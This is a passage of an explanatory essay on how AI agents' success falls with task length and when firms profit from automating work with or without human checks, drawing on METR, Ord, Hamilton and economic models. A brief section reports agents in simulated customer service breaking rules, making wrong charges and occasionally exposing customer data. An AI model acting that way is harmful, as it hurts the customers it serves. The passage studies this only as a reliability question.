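### A constant hazard rate

A curve fitted mostly to 50% and 80% success doesn't reveal much about 99%, the level at which an employer might stop supervising. For that, one needs a theory of how failures arise. Ord, in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, proposed the simplest one in May 2025. He assumed that the hazard rate, the chance of failing in the next stretch of a task given no failure so far, stays the same throughout. The success rate then decays like a radioactive isotope:

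P(success) = 2^(−t/h)

This is the compounding rule with task length measured in human minutes instead of steps, and the 50% horizon h is the half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work.

The model has only one parameter, yet Ord judged that it fits METR's data about as well as the log-logistic curve, which has two. It predicts an 80% horizon 0.32 times as long as the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the measured ratio was about 0.25, which is within the margin of error of that prediction.

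A constant hazard rate did not fit the human data. People's success rate on METR's tasks was about 50% at an hour and a half and still above 20% at 12 hours. With a constant hazard rate, it would have fallen to 0.4% by then, after eight half-lives. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting their earlier mistakes. He also pointed out that the human curve combines people of different ability. As tasks get longer, more of the successes come from the strongest people, which makes the average hazard rate appear to fall even if each person's is constant.

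### A declining hazard rate

In January 2026 Hamilton (2026) tested Ord's assumption by fitting a Weibull curve, a standard tool in medical survival studies that allows the hazard rate to change:

P(success) = exp(−(t/λ)^k)

The scale λ stretches the curve along the time axis, and the shape k determines how the hazard rate changes during a task. The hazard rate is constant if k equals 1, which gives Ord's model. It rises if k is above 1 and falls if k is below 1.

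Hamilton found k below 1 for every model he tested. It was between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models and about 0.37 for humans. Ord accepted the result the following month. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he puts the typical value for AI agents at about 0.6. At that value, the hazard rate falls by about a quarter each time an agent doubles the length of task it has completed without failure. For humans it falls by about a third.

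Newer models do better because their hazard rate is lower at every point in a task, while k has changed little over the years. Hamilton also found no correlation between k and model size. If he is right, scaling makes agents less likely to fail overall but does not make their hazard rate decline during a task the way people's does.

The falling hazard rate may reflect differences in difficulty between tasks rather than agents getting more reliable as they work. METR measured success on separate tasks of different lengths, not at successive points within one task. Ord noted in 2025 that if some tasks are much harder than others of the same length, the combined curve will show a falling hazard rate even if the rate within each task is constant. Tasks of similar length do vary widely in difficulty. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes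 to 3 hours it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. This variation may also explain why METR's result differs from that of Sinha and colleagues, who followed models through one long task and saw accuracy fall as the running sum went on.

### How long is the 99% horizon?

In the Weibull model, the ratio of the 99% horizon to the 50% horizon depends only on the shape:

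t₉₉ / t₅₀ = (ln(1/0.99) / ln 2)^(1/k) = (1/69)^(1/k)

With a constant hazard rate, k is 1 and the 99% horizon is 1/69 of the 50% horizon, as in the compounding rule. The ratio falls to 1/110 when k is 0.9, the top of Hamilton's range, and to about 1/1,160 when k is 0.6. A declining hazard rate shortens the 99% horizon because it concentrates failures early in a task, but it also makes the agent more likely to succeed at very long tasks. At ten times its 50% horizon, the agent succeeds 6% of the time if k is 0.6 and 0.1% of the time if k is 1.

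The next table applies the three curves to a model with a 50% horizon of 17.4 hours, the figure for the early version of Claude Mythos Preview. The log-logistic curve uses METR's average slope.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | 99.9% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard rate | 5.6 hours | 15 minutes | 90 seconds |
| Log-logistic, slope 2.0 | 3.5 hours | 5 minutes | 21 seconds |
| Weibull, shape 0.6 | 2.6 hours | 54 seconds | 1 second |

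METR's measured 80% horizon for this model is 3.1 hours, with a confidence interval from 1.6 to 6.7 hours. All three curves have 80% horizons inside that interval, but their 99% horizons differ by a factor of 17. The log-logistic and Weibull curves differ even more in Hamilton's own fits, where Ord reports that the log-logistic's 99% horizon is 20 times as long as the Weibull's. A log-logistic slope of about 2.6 instead of 2.0 would produce that gap.

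The available data do not show which curve is right. Hamilton compared the Weibull and log-logistic fits, and each did better for seven models. A combined analysis slightly favoured the log-logistic, while Ord slightly favours the Weibull because he finds it more plausible a priori. The curves differ noticeably only on tasks that agents almost always complete, and Hamilton estimates that distinguishing failure rates of around 0.01% would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks.

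METR gives similar reasons for not publishing a 99% horizon. Estimating one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could change the result. Even on tasks of 30 seconds or less, people failed 13 of the 249 attempts METR recorded, a success rate of 95%, so a 99% horizon may not exist for humans on this suite.

Failures on easy tasks also distort the horizons METR does publish. METR recalculated the curve for Claude Opus 4.6 as if it had succeeded on every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes. The model's 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered record was strictly better, because the curve became steeper without failures on the easiest tasks. For one alternative curve, METR assumed that a model fails at least one time in 200 on any task, so no task is short enough for 99.9% success.

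METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at about the same pace as the 50% and 80% horizons. If so, how long the 99% horizon takes to reach the current 50% horizon depends on the shape of the curve relating success rate to task length. If horizons double every four months, the delay is about two years with a constant hazard rate and nearly three and a half years with a shape parameter of 0.6. For a 99% horizon of one hour, a model would need a 50% horizon of 69 hours in the first case and 1,160 hours in the second.

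### The survey of worker evaluations

METR's tasks cover only a small part of paid work. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) covers a much wider range. The title contrasts two ways AI could advance. In a crashing wave, models quickly go from failing to succeeding at a narrow band of tasks. In a rising tide, they improve gradually on tasks of all lengths.

The MIT researchers started from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do in each occupation. They had GPT-4 select the tasks where a language model could cut the time needed by at least 10%, which left 11,768 of 18,786 tasks. GPT-5 then wrote realistic examples of these tasks, each about 150 words long and containing all the information needed. The results so far cover 12,078 examples of 6,648 tasks. For each example, the researchers asked five models, from a pool of 41 released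 between June 2023 and August 2025, for an answer of no more than 700 words.

People with at least six months' experience in the occupation rated the answers without being told that an AI had written them. They gave more than 60,000 ratings on a scale from 1 to 9, based on how a manager would view the work. An answer scoring 1 to 3 needs substantial or complete rework, and one scoring 4 to 6 is useful after editing. An answer scoring 7 is just good enough to use as is, one scoring 8 matches the work of an average worker, and one scoring 9 is better than that. Across all models, 60% of answers scored at least 7, about 50% scored at least 8, and 27% scored 9.

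Success rates fell surprisingly little as tasks got longer. Each tenfold increase in the time a task takes a human lowered the log-odds of scoring at least 7 by 0.27, which would reduce a 60% success rate by about 6.6 percentage points. The decrease in log-odds varied by type of work, from 0.39 in personal care to nothing measurable in about half of the job families. Legal work had the lowest success rate, at 49.8%, but showed no clear relation between success and task length.

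The best models' success rate on tasks of about an hour and a half rose steadily from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Mertens and colleagues project that, if the trend continues, success rates will reach 88% to 97% on most of these tasks by 2030, or 78% to 91% if the work must be better than an average person's. They regard these figures as upper bounds, because growth in compute may slow and better algorithms may become harder to find.

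A curve as flat as MIT's also means that breaking work into shorter tasks does little for reliability. During the period studied, the best models never reached 80% success on tasks longer than about five minutes. If the curve is extended to 99% success, tasks would have to be about a trillion times shorter still, and no real task is that short. Under MIT's curve, an employer who wants more reliable work has to wait for better models, while under METR's steeper curve, assigning smaller tasks also helps.

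### Flat curves and gradual progress

A flat slope does not by itself show that change will be gradual, although Mertens and colleagues treat it as evidence of this. If success rates were about 50% at every task length and a new model raised the log-odds by 2 on every task, success would rise to about 88% at all lengths at once. That is more abrupt than improvement that reaches one length after another. Something similar happens in METR's data for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes, where Fithian found that difficulty hardly rises with length.

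The better evidence for gradual change is that success rates in the survey rose by only 8 to 10 percentage points a year. Measured by task length, the same progress looks faster than METR's, because the length of task that models could complete at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months. When success rates fall only slightly with task length, a small rise in them greatly increases that length, so Mertens and colleagues prefer to measure progress by success rates.

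Converting both results to log-odds makes them comparable. The survey's doubling time and slope imply a gain of about 0.36 log-odds a year, enough to raise a 50% success rate to 59%. METR's data, with a doubling time of about 129 days and an average slope of 0.6 per doubling, imply a gain of about 1.7 a year, enough to raise it to 85%. Measured in log-odds, success on METR's software tasks has been rising nearly five times as fast, even though the survey has the shorter doubling time.

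### Why the slopes differ

Mertens and colleagues reanalysed METR's original data and found a slope of 1.08, about half the average that METR reports. The most likely reason is that they fitted one curve to all the models. A combined curve for GPT-2 (with a horizon of two seconds) and o3 (110 minutes) declines more gently than the curve for either model alone. A slope of 1.08 would also make 80% horizons about 19 times shorter than 50% horizons, but METR measured a factor of four to six. In the survey, by contrast, curves for individual models were mostly no steeper than the combined one. For a single model, the slopes in the two studies therefore differ by a factor of about seven.

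Subject matter explains little of the difference between the survey's slope and METR's. Computer and mathematical occupations in the survey had a slope of 0.29, close to the overall figure. METR's shortest tasks also explain little, since leaving them out only reduced its slope from 1.08 to 0.99. Workers' estimates of how long tasks take are imprecise, which flattens the survey's curve, but Mertens and colleagues calculate that the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to account for the difference.

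The choice and format of the tasks probably matter more. An agent in METR's tests might take hundreds of actions to edit files, run programs and fix problems. In the survey, a model gets everything it needs in a short prompt and writes one answer of at most 700 words. The same assignment might take a human ten hours of reading and drafting, but the model has no long chain of actions in which errors could build up. The selection process also removed tasks that depend on outside files or repeated exchanges with other people.

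Mertens and colleagues use a simple model to show how this could flatten the curve. In the model, the number of critical steps in a task grows as its length raised to the power γ, and σ measures how much the number of steps an AI model can complete varies for other reasons. The slope is then γ/σ. If steps grow in proportion to length in METR's tasks and σ is the same in both studies, the survey's slope implies that making a survey task ten times longer multiplies its critical steps by only about 1.4. A larger σ would also flatten the curve, so the slope alone is not enough to tell the two explanations apart.

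Scoring also differs, since an automatic test can fail a program for a single bug, while a person reading a plausible report may miss a mistake. Random errors by raters would flatten the curve, but not by enough to explain the gap between slopes of 2.0 and 0.27. If raters misjudged one answer in five, a slope of 2.0 would fall to about 1.2 near the middle of the curve. They would have to misjudge 43% of answers, which is close to guessing, to lower it to 0.27.

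Systematic differences in how raters judge tasks could have a larger effect. Raters may be more lenient with long assignments, which are harder to check, and stricter about tone or judgment in short ones. The fitted curve for mid-2024 gives a success rate of only 67% on tasks of about six minutes, and compounding errors are unlikely to cause so many failures on such short tasks. METR has also found that its agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when automatic tests score it.

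The steep curve is therefore the better guide to how agents perform on long chains of actions in software, while the flat curve better fits written work that a model can produce in one go. Many jobs combine both. Neither study measured how success rates fall with length on long projects where requirements shift and several people are involved.

### Larger models and longer tasks

The two kinds of task may also respond differently to model size. In the survey, success rates fell more steeply with task length for models with more than 100 billion parameters (a slope of 0.32) than for smaller ones (0.23). The larger models' advantage shrank by about two percentage points with each tenfold increase in length. This effect is modest but statistically significant, and it remained after the researchers accounted for release date. Newer models, by contrast, improved on older ones by about the same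 amount at every length.

Sinha and colleagues' running-sum experiment gave nearly the opposite result, with larger models lasting for more steps. Every step in their task depended on earlier ones, so any improvement in step accuracy directly increased the length a model could complete. They also compared models within the same family, which share a training method, whereas the survey's groups mix models from many developers.

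Mertens and colleagues suggest that models may need additional training, including reinforcement learning, to combine the parts of a long task. A larger model might therefore do each part better without being much better at combining them. If so, using compute only to make models larger would add most to the value of short written work and long mechanical procedures, and less to long assignments that require planning and judgment.

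## When it pays to let AI work unchecked

A firm can get useful work out of an AI system that often fails, as long as someone checks the output and has the system try again after each failure. The limit is then the time people spend checking. For each step of a task, the firm can have a person do it or have AI do it and check the result. It can also let AI do several steps in a row and check only the last. This third option removes most of the checks but is worthwhile only when AI is accurate enough at each step, so it could produce the thresholds on which the argument for convexity relies.

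### One check for several steps

*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models this choice for a firm whose product requires a fixed sequence of steps. In one example, a data scientist defines a business question, fetches the data, builds an analysis, drafts a report and presents the findings. AI could do the middle three steps, and the data scientist would read only the draft report. Demirer and colleagues call such a run of steps an AI chain. The model is close to what economists call O-ring production, where one bad part spoils the whole.

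An attempt at a chain succeeds only if every step in it succeeds, and the firm reruns the whole chain until the output passes the check. If v is the time a worker needs to instruct the AI and check its last output once, and p₁ to pₙ are the step accuracies, the expected worker time is

cost = v / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)

The product in the denominator is the chance that one attempt succeeds. A chain that succeeds half the time needs two attempts on average, and so two checks. The model sets the cost of running the AI to zero, which is roughly right for a firm on a flat subscription.

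Suppose a job has ten steps that each take 10 minutes by hand, or 100 minutes in total, and one check takes 20 minutes.

| Step accuracy | Chance that all ten steps succeed | Worker time with a single chain | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | 186 minutes | none |
| 85% | 20% | 102 minutes | none |
| 90% | 35% | 57 minutes | 43 minutes |
| 95% | 60% | 33 minutes | 67 minutes |
| 99% | 90% | 22 minutes | 78 minutes |
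| 99.9% | 99% | 20 minutes | 80 minutes |

Below a step accuracy of about 85%, the firm does better by hand, and improvements in the AI are worth nothing to it. Above that threshold, the saving rises from zero, steeply at first, then levels off as worker time approaches the 20 minutes of a single check. The first percentage point above break-even saves about 11 minutes, while going from 99% to 100% saves about 2. The curve is convex only around the point where AI starts to save time, and above that point each further gain in accuracy adds less.

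The time saved levels off even more sharply when capability is measured as the negative logarithm of the error rate, the scale on which returns to compute are logarithmic. Cutting the error rate from 10% to 1% saves 35 minutes, and cutting it from 1% to 0.1% saves 2 minutes. If both cuts require the same multiple of compute, the second takes far more compute and saves about a twentieth as much time.

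### Checking more often

A firm can also divide the work into shorter chains. Two chains of five steps, each with its own 20-minute check, break even at a step accuracy of 83% and remain cheaper than a single chain up to 87%. The first percentage point above break-even saves about 6 minutes, compared with 11 for the single chain. The firm therefore starts to benefit at a lower accuracy, but its savings grow more gradually.

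Shorter chains matter more in long jobs. With 100 such steps, which take 1,000 minutes by hand, a single chain doesn't save time until step accuracy reaches 96%. But at 90% accuracy, the firm could use ten chains of ten steps and finish in 574 minutes. The fastest chain length is roughly one divided by the error rate, so about 10 steps at 90% accuracy and 100 at 99%. If the firm can place checks wherever it likes, AI starts to save time at about 83% accuracy for any job of five steps or more.

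*Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) gives a formula for this kind of checking that also counts the cost of running the AI. If the agent makes an error with probability ε at each step, and a check after every k steps sends failed work back to the last accepted point, the expected cost of n steps is

T(k) = (n/k)(k + c)(1 − ε)^(−k)

where c is the cost of a check relative to one call to the model. With an error rate of 5%, the cheapest plan is to check every four steps if a check costs as much as one call, and about every 17 steps if it costs as much as a hundred. Automatic tests make frequent checks cheap in software. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, suggest that AI products first spread in chat, images and short pieces of code because people can check these in seconds.

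A person who finds the faulty step might also correct it and let the AI continue from there, so failures would cost even less. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a study of how well people find errors in finished agent runs, leaves such repairs to future work. Sharp thresholds are therefore most likely where checks are expensive or where nobody can judge the work until it is finished.

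### Weak steps inside a chain

Giving AI a step that a person does better can still save time, because a chain needs only one check. Demirer and colleagues show this with a three-step example in arbitrary units of time.

| Step | Time by hand | Time for one check | AI success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25 | 25 | 95% |
| Second | 6 | 3.5 | 30% |
| Third | 8 | 4 | 90% |

If the firm handles each step separately, the first two are cheaper by hand and the third is cheaper with AI, for a total cost of 35.4. Having AI do all three in a chain costs 4 / (0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9), or 15.6. The chain fails about three times in four, mostly because of the second step, but each failure adds only a short check of the third step's output. The firm also avoids 25 units of work on the first step.

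This result depends on the strong assumption that a 4-unit check of the final output reveals any mistake made in the first step, even though checking that step alone would take 25 units. If the worker had to check all three outputs after every attempt, the chain would take 127 units. It would still take fewer units than the alternative only if one check took less than about 9.

The order of steps also matters. In another of the paper's examples, a job has two steps that AI does fairly well and two that it does badly. If the two kinds of step alternate, the firm does everything by hand, at a cost of 28. If the two steps AI does fairly well are next to each other, AI does both with one check and the cost falls to 24.2. Burnham's *How AI is reshaping workflows and redefining jobs* reports the researchers' comparison of lecturing with tutoring. Lecturers prepare their material in advance, so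 AI can do several steps together, but tutors go back and forth with a student and have few consecutive steps to hand over.

These features make the gains from better AI uneven. Demirer and colleagues represent the general quality of AI by a number α between 0 and 1, and AI succeeds at a step of difficulty d with probability α^d. Their example has one easy step (d = 1) and one hard step (d = 11), which together cost 14 units by hand. The firm uses no AI when α is below 0.5, uses it only for the easy step between 0.5 and about 0.92, and chains the two steps above 0.92. Raising α from 0.5 to 0.92 saves 3.7 units, and raising it from 0.92 to 1 saves another 6.3. A small improvement in α saves almost thirty times as much just above 0.92 as just below it.

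They also prove a general version of this result. As long as the firm keeps the same arrangement, further improvements in AI bring diminishing gains. When it switches to a new arrangement, the gain from the next improvement never falls and usually jumps. This is the clearest theoretical support for the idea that value can rise faster than capability, but it implies a curve that usually steepens at each switch and flattens between switches. When the switches happen depends on the details of each job.

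### Evidence from occupations and business processes

Demirer and colleagues looked for signs of chaining in two sets of data. The first covers 872 occupations in the O*NET catalogue. They used Anthropic's records of conversations with Claude to identify the tasks that people already use AI for. O*NET doesn't record the order of tasks, so they had GPT-5-mini propose one. The second set contains 525 business processes, such as procurement and order management, whose steps practitioners had listed in order. They matched each step to the most similar O*NET task to judge whether AI does it.

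If firms use chains, the steps that AI does should be next to each other, and to a small extent they are. Runs of consecutive AI-executed steps averaged 1.45 steps in the occupations and 1.16 in the business processes. Both figures are higher than the averages from 1,000 random shuffles of the steps, but they are low enough that most runs must be a single step.

The second test compares similar tasks in different occupations. AI is 11 percentage points more likely to do a task when it also does the task immediately before or after it. Part of that gap arises because some kinds of occupation use more AI throughout. When the comparison is limited to tasks within the same occupational group or the same type of activity, the gap shrinks to between 4 and 6 points, and whether AI does tasks two places away makes no measurable difference. The remaining gap is still sizeable, since AI does about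 13% of all O*NET tasks.

The third test is whether firms use AI less when the steps suited to it are scattered. They do in the business processes, where an increase of one standard deviation in scatter is associated with a fall of 0.26 to 0.35 standard deviations in the share of steps that AI does. In the occupations, the estimates range from −0.01 to −0.09 and are statistically indistinguishable from zero. Demirer and colleagues suggest that scatter is easier to detect where people recorded the order of steps than where a language model guessed it.

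They describe all three results as associations, not causal effects. Adjacent tasks may resemble each other in ways that the controls don't capture, which would produce clusters even if grouping tasks didn't reduce checking. The data also don't show whether a person checked only the last output, so a run of AI-executed tasks may not be a chain as the model defines it. None of the tests examines whether gains jump when AI quality passes a threshold, which is the part of the theory that matters most for convexity. Testing that would require following the same jobs as AI improves.

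### Errors that a check misses

The model assumes that one check finds every error and takes the same time however long the chain is. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge the second simplification and argue that chaining still works if each added step adds less time to the check than the step would take on its own. Longer checks would raise the break-even threshold, though. If every step after the first added 4 minutes to the check in the ten-step example, checking the chain would take 56 minutes. The threshold for the single chain would rise from 85% to 94%, and the chain could never save more than 44 minutes.

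Missed errors make a chain look more efficient than it is. Suppose the 20-minute check catches nine failures in ten. At a step accuracy of 90%, average worker time falls from 57 to 48 minutes because some wrong results pass and aren't rerun. But 16% of accepted results are then wrong, compared with 1% at 99% step accuracy. If the firm later loses 400 minutes to each wrong result, the chain breaks even at a step accuracy of about 91%. A firm that tracks only the time workers spend on the chain would therefore start using AI too early.

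Errors are also harder to correct at the end of a chain. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) describes an experiment that planted false values in a pipeline of AI agents producing a report. Without any check, 60.7% of the false values survived. An automatic check at the end reduced this only to 58.4%, while checks after every hand-off reduced it to 16.2%. The comparison understates what a final check can do, because the one in the experiment could detect errors but not correct them, whereas the firm in the chaining model would run everything again. Even with frequent checks, in about a third of the cases they caught, the next agent left out the false value but did not replace it with the correct one.

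### Dropping the last check

As long as a person checks every result, worker time in the ten-step example can't fall below 20 minutes. To go lower, the firm has to release some work without any check. If q is the chance that the whole chain succeeds and L is the loss from releasing a bad result, expressed in minutes of working time, dropping the check pays when

(1 − q) L < v / q

At a step accuracy of 99%, the ten-step chain fails about one time in ten, and the firm should drop the check only if a bad result costs less than about 4 hours of work. At 99.9% the limit is 34 hours, and at 99.99% it is 334 hours. Each tenfold cut in the error rate therefore lets the firm skip the check on work where mistakes cost about ten times as much. This second threshold requires much higher accuracy than the one at which AI starts to pay, and it is hard for a firm to locate because 99% horizons are so uncertain.

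L is an average, so rare disasters can dominate it. If 99 failures in 100 waste 10 minutes each and the last wastes 10,000, the average is about 110 minutes. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) found a similar imbalance in simulated customer service. The newest models broke the rules less often than older ones, and most violations were mild, with wrong charges or refunds the most common. Severe failures, such as exposing a customer's data, were rare, but the paper describes them as serious obstacles to deployment in high-stakes work.

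The firm may also bear only part of the loss. Suppose a bad result does 2,000 minutes' worth of damage. A firm that bears all of it should keep checking until step accuracy reaches 99.9%. If customers or the public bear nine tenths, the firm gains from dropping the check once accuracy reaches 98.8%. A firm's gain from crossing the second threshold can therefore exceed the gain to society. Catalini and colleagues expect this problem to grow, because computing keeps making AI work cheaper while human checking time remains scarce.

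Using a second AI system as the checker would avoid the cost of human checking, but Catalini and colleagues warn that the two systems may share blind spots. Suppose a chain fails 10% of the time. If the checker's errors are independent of the chain's and it misses a tenth of the failures, 1% of all results are wrong but accepted. If half of the failures fall in a shared blind spot, the checker misses all of those, and at least 5% of all results are wrong but accepted.

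Human checkers don't always help. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) studies a person who treats an AI recommendation as independent evidence when both have drawn on the same facts. For example, a doctor who has read the same X-ray as an AI system becomes too confident when they agree. If the person and the AI rely on largely different information, the best arrangement moves gradually from a person with AI help to AI alone as the AI improves. If their information overlaps heavily, AI help makes the person's decisions worse, and the best arrangement switches directly from the person alone to the AI alone. The result is theoretical, but it gives a reason for abrupt thresholds that doesn't depend on the cost of checking.

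### Consistency and average accuracy

Two agents with the same average success rate can be worth very different amounts, depending on whether their failures are predictable. Suppose an agent completes 90% of the jobs in the earlier example, which take 100 minutes by hand and 20 minutes to check. If failures are random, the firm checks each result and reruns the failures, which takes an average of 22 minutes per job. If the agent always fails on the same tenth of jobs, rerunning them is useless, so the firm checks every job once and does the failures by hand, which takes an average of 30 minutes. But if the firm knows in advance which jobs will fail, it can do those by hand and leave the rest unchecked, which takes an average of 10 minutes.

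The chaining model assumes that failures are random, but real agents fail at some tasks randomly and at others every time. METR's GPT-5 results, for instance, include many tasks at which the model always failed, and no number of reruns would complete those.

Rabanser and colleagues measured consistency by running 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task in two benchmarks. They scored each task as (2s − 1)², where s is the share of runs that succeeded. An agent that always succeeds or always fails at a task scores 1, one that succeeds in four runs out of five scores 0.36, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. All the models had low consistency, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. A broader reliability score also covers rephrased instructions and how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results. It improved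 moderately in simulated customer service and hardly at all on GAIA, a test of general assistance.

To check only some answers, a firm needs agents that can flag the ones likely to be wrong. Recent models have generally become better at this on a customer-service test but not on the GAIA benchmark, where some of the newest are worse than their predecessors. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that people may be able to tolerate unpredictable failures on one task in ten from an assistant they supervise, but not from a system that works alone. Their evidence is narrow, because the customer-service test has only 26 tasks and they used only one software set-up per benchmark.

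*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap on questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The test has 544 questions in groups of four close variants. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When a group counted only if a model answered every variant correctly on every try, those five models averaged 85.8%. Part of that fall is due to compounding, because four independent answers that are each right 97% of the time are all right only 89% of the time. The test also exaggerates everyday failure rates, since the researchers built it from questions that at least one leading model had got wrong.

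The differences between models are more informative about convexity. Each of the 12 models that Kelly and colleagues compare most closely could solve at least 98.5% of the groups when given four tries. The share of groups they got right every time ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%, so even the strongest model failed at least once on about one group in 13. A benchmark that gives credit for one success in several tries would rank these models as nearly equal, although a firm would have to check the weakest constantly.

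## Why automating the last part of a job can matter most

An AI system reliable enough to work unchecked may still do only some of the tasks in a job. If the tasks were independent, value would rise in proportion to the number automated. Two economic theories explain why it might not. In one, a worker who hands over some tasks has more time for the others and does them better. In the other, doing one task teaches the worker something useful for the next, so handing it over makes the remaining work harder.

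### Kremer's O-ring theory

Both theories build on the idea that tasks are complements, an idea that the economist Michael Kremer put into a simple form in 1993. Imas explains in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* that Kremer named his O-ring theory after the faulty seal that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In the theory, a product's value depends on multiplying the quality of each step, as in the compounding rule.

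Suppose a product requires five tasks, each done with a quality of 0.5, where 1 is perfect. If output depends on the qualities multiplied together, it is 0.5⁵, or about 3% of the maximum. Perfecting the tasks one at a time raises output to 6%, 13%, 25%, 50% and finally 100%. Each improvement doubles output, but the first adds 3 percentage points and the last adds 50. If output depended on the average quality instead, every improvement would add 10 points.

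It doesn't matter which task comes last. *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022), a review of social science research, quotes the economist David Autor as saying that when machines make some steps more reliable, cheaper or faster, the remaining human steps become more valuable.

### Reallocated time

Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, add a worker who has only h hours to divide among a job's n tasks. If the worker does a task, its quality is the worker's productivity, a, times the hours spent on it. For a fixed rent, the firm can instead have a machine do the task with quality θ. Output is the product of the n task qualities.

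The worker does best by dividing the time evenly, so output before automation is

(ah/n)^n

If machines take over k of the tasks, the worker divides the same hours among the remaining n − k, and output becomes

θ^k × (ah/(n − k))^(n − k)

If a worker with a productivity of 0.5 splits an eight-hour day evenly across a job's four tasks, each task gets two hours and has a quality of 1, and output is also 1. Quality has no upper limit in this version.

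| Tasks automated | Worker's hours on each remaining task | Output if θ = 0.5 | Output if θ = 1 | Output if θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 1.19 | 2.37 | 4.74 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.5 | 4 | 32 |
| 4 | none | 0.06 | 1 | 16 |

When a machine half as good as the worker takes over one task, output still rises by 19%, because the worker gains 40 minutes for each of the other three. Imas calls this the focus effect. When only one task is left, the worker spends the whole day on it and reaches a quality of 4, so automating it lowers output unless the machine's quality is higher than 4. But the firm then saves the worker's pay and can expand without hiring.

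Gans and Goldfarb also find that firms may have to automate several tasks together, even when machines improve smoothly. Suppose a unit of output is worth $100 a day and a machine rents for $150 a day per task. If machine quality is 0.99, no number of machines is worth renting. At 1.01, the firm would still lose about $11 a day by renting one machine, but it would earn $8 a day by renting two. It goes from automating none of the job to automating half of it at once.

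The machine supplier's revenue jumps from nothing to $300 a day, while the firm's profit starts near zero and grows as the machines improve. If the rent mostly covers the cost of running the machines, the jump in sales is much larger than the jump in economic value.

Gans and Goldfarb's third result is that pay can rise under partial automation. At a machine quality of 1.5, the firm in the example automates three tasks and has $900 a day left after rent, compared with $100 before automation. The firm still needs the worker, so competition between employers could turn much of that into wages. But at a quality of about 1.57, four machines bring in enough to cover their rent without any worker. From then on, the firm can add as many sets of machines as it likes, as long as it can sell the extra output at the same price.

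Higher pay per worker doesn't guarantee more jobs. In Imas's example, workers who each made one calculator a day learn to make ten. If customers want no more calculators than before, the firm lays off nine out of ten workers. Employment grows only if sales rise by a larger percentage than the price falls.

### The incentive to finish a job

Imas argues that firms have the strongest reason to automate a task when it is the only one left. Suppose automating a task costs $10 million and the workers who do it earn a total of $8 million a year. If they have no other tasks, the firm saves all their wages and recovers its investment in 15 months. If they still have 19 other tasks, the firm has to keep them, and even if it could save a twentieth of their wages, recovering the investment would take 25 years.

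One reader commenting on the article predicts that firms will therefore wait until they can automate everything that remains, so employees will become more and more valuable until their jobs suddenly disappear. The focus effect works against this, because although automating the last task saves the most, the machine has to compete with a person who does nothing else.

Imas argues that a worker's risk from AI depends more on how many core tasks the job has than on the share of them AI can do. A management consultant has at least seven or eight, including data analysis, client communication and team coordination. Long-haul truck driving has only a few, and about 3 million Americans drive trucks for a living. Imas therefore considers truck drivers at greater risk, although indices that count the tasks AI can help with usually rank consultants as more exposed.

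### From machine quality to output

When the qualities of a job's tasks multiply together, output can grow much faster than the quality of the machines. If machines of quality θ do k tasks, output is proportional to θ^k, so a one per cent improvement in the machines raises output by about k per cent. With Ord's exponent, b had to be 20 for value to grow in proportion to compute. A job with 20 automated tasks would have a b of 20 if machine quality equalled one divided by the error rate.

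That result depends on quality having no upper limit. If quality is the probability of doing a task correctly, it can't exceed 1, so the gains level off once errors are rare, just as the gains in an AI chain do. O-ring production can support continued tenfold increases in compute only where better results keep adding value long after mistakes become rare, as they might in research or design.

The focus effect also requires workers to have a use for the time they save. *The Directions of Technical Change* (2026) notes that workers in most models can shift effort freely between tasks, and analyses what happens when they can't. In the four-task example, a worker who can't use the freed time gains nothing from a machine of quality 1, whichever tasks it takes over, and loses output if the machine's quality is below 1.

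### Learning across tasks

Philip Trammell's *Workflows and Automation*, a working paper from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, starts by asking why employers hire people for whole jobs instead of paying for tasks one by one. He answers that doing one task may make a person more productive at related tasks. He calls a cluster of tasks with strong spillovers such as these a workflow, and shows that the spillovers can make output convex in the number of automated tasks.

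In a post quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The import of cross-task productivity*, Trammell gives the example of a programmer who spends half the day writing code and half debugging it. AI can write the code but can't debug it. Let s be the programmer's speed at debugging AI-written code, relative to debugging code written by hand. In an eight-hour day, automating the coding saves

8 − 4/s hours

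If s is 1, the programmer saves four hours. If s is 0.75, the saving falls to 2 hours 40 minutes, and at 0.5 it disappears. Below 0.5, writing the code by hand is faster. Automating the debugging as well saves all the remaining time, so whenever s is below 1, automating the second half of the job saves more time than automating the first.

The same reasoning applies to longer workflows. Suppose a workflow has four two-hour tasks, and each task AI takes over reduces the worker's speed on the remaining tasks by an eighth of its original level.

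| Tasks automated | Speed on remaining tasks | Human hours needed | Hours saved by the latest task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 8 | – |
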